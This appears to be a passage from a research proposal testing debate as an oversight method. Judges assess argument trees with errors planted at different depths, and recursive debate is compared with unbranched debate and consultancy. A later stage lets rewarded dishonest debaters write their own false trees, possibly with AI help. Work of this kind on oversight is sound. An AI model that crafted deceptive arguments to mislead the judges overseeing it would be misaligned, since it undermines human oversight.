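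Each tree would come in a sound version with a true root claim and several flawed versions with a false one. Someone who takes no part in the debates would plant a single error at a chosen depth in each flawed version. An error near the top might be treating two conditions as alternatives when the rules require both, and one at the bottom might be a wrong date. The trees would all be the same size, so a deeper flaw wouldn't also mean a longer argument.

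The same judges would see recursive debates, unbranched debates and consultancies about these trees, and would have ten minutes in each to decide whether the root claim is true. No judge would see the same argument twice.

In half of the debates about flawed trees, the experimenter would tell the honest challenger where the flaw is, and in the rest she would have to find it herself. If recursive debate does well only when she is told, the problem is finding the flaw. If it does badly even then, the problem is the judge or shifting meanings, and the transcripts should help show which. If recursion works as intended, its accuracy should stay steady as the flaw moves deeper, while the accuracy of unbranched debate falls. If both stay steady, recursion is unnecessary for arguments of this size.

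About 200 sessions per format would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. The three formats would need 600 sessions in all, about 50 percent more than the NYU team collected in seven months. If half of the trees were sound and the flaws were spread evenly over four depths, each format would have only 25 sessions per depth, so the analysis should test for a trend across depths instead of comparing individual depths. The experimenter would need somewhat more sessions if results on the same argument tend to agree. She would also have to set the rules and the analysis beforehand and let the debaters practise until they stop improving.

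Planted flaws are probably easier to expose than flaws an opponent chooses. A second stage could therefore keep the same rules but offer prizes to dishonest debaters who write their own false trees, with AI help if they like. It would use new judges and give honest debaters no hints. If accuracy was high with planted flaws but dropped sharply in this stage, the first result would have depended on where the experimenter put the flaws.
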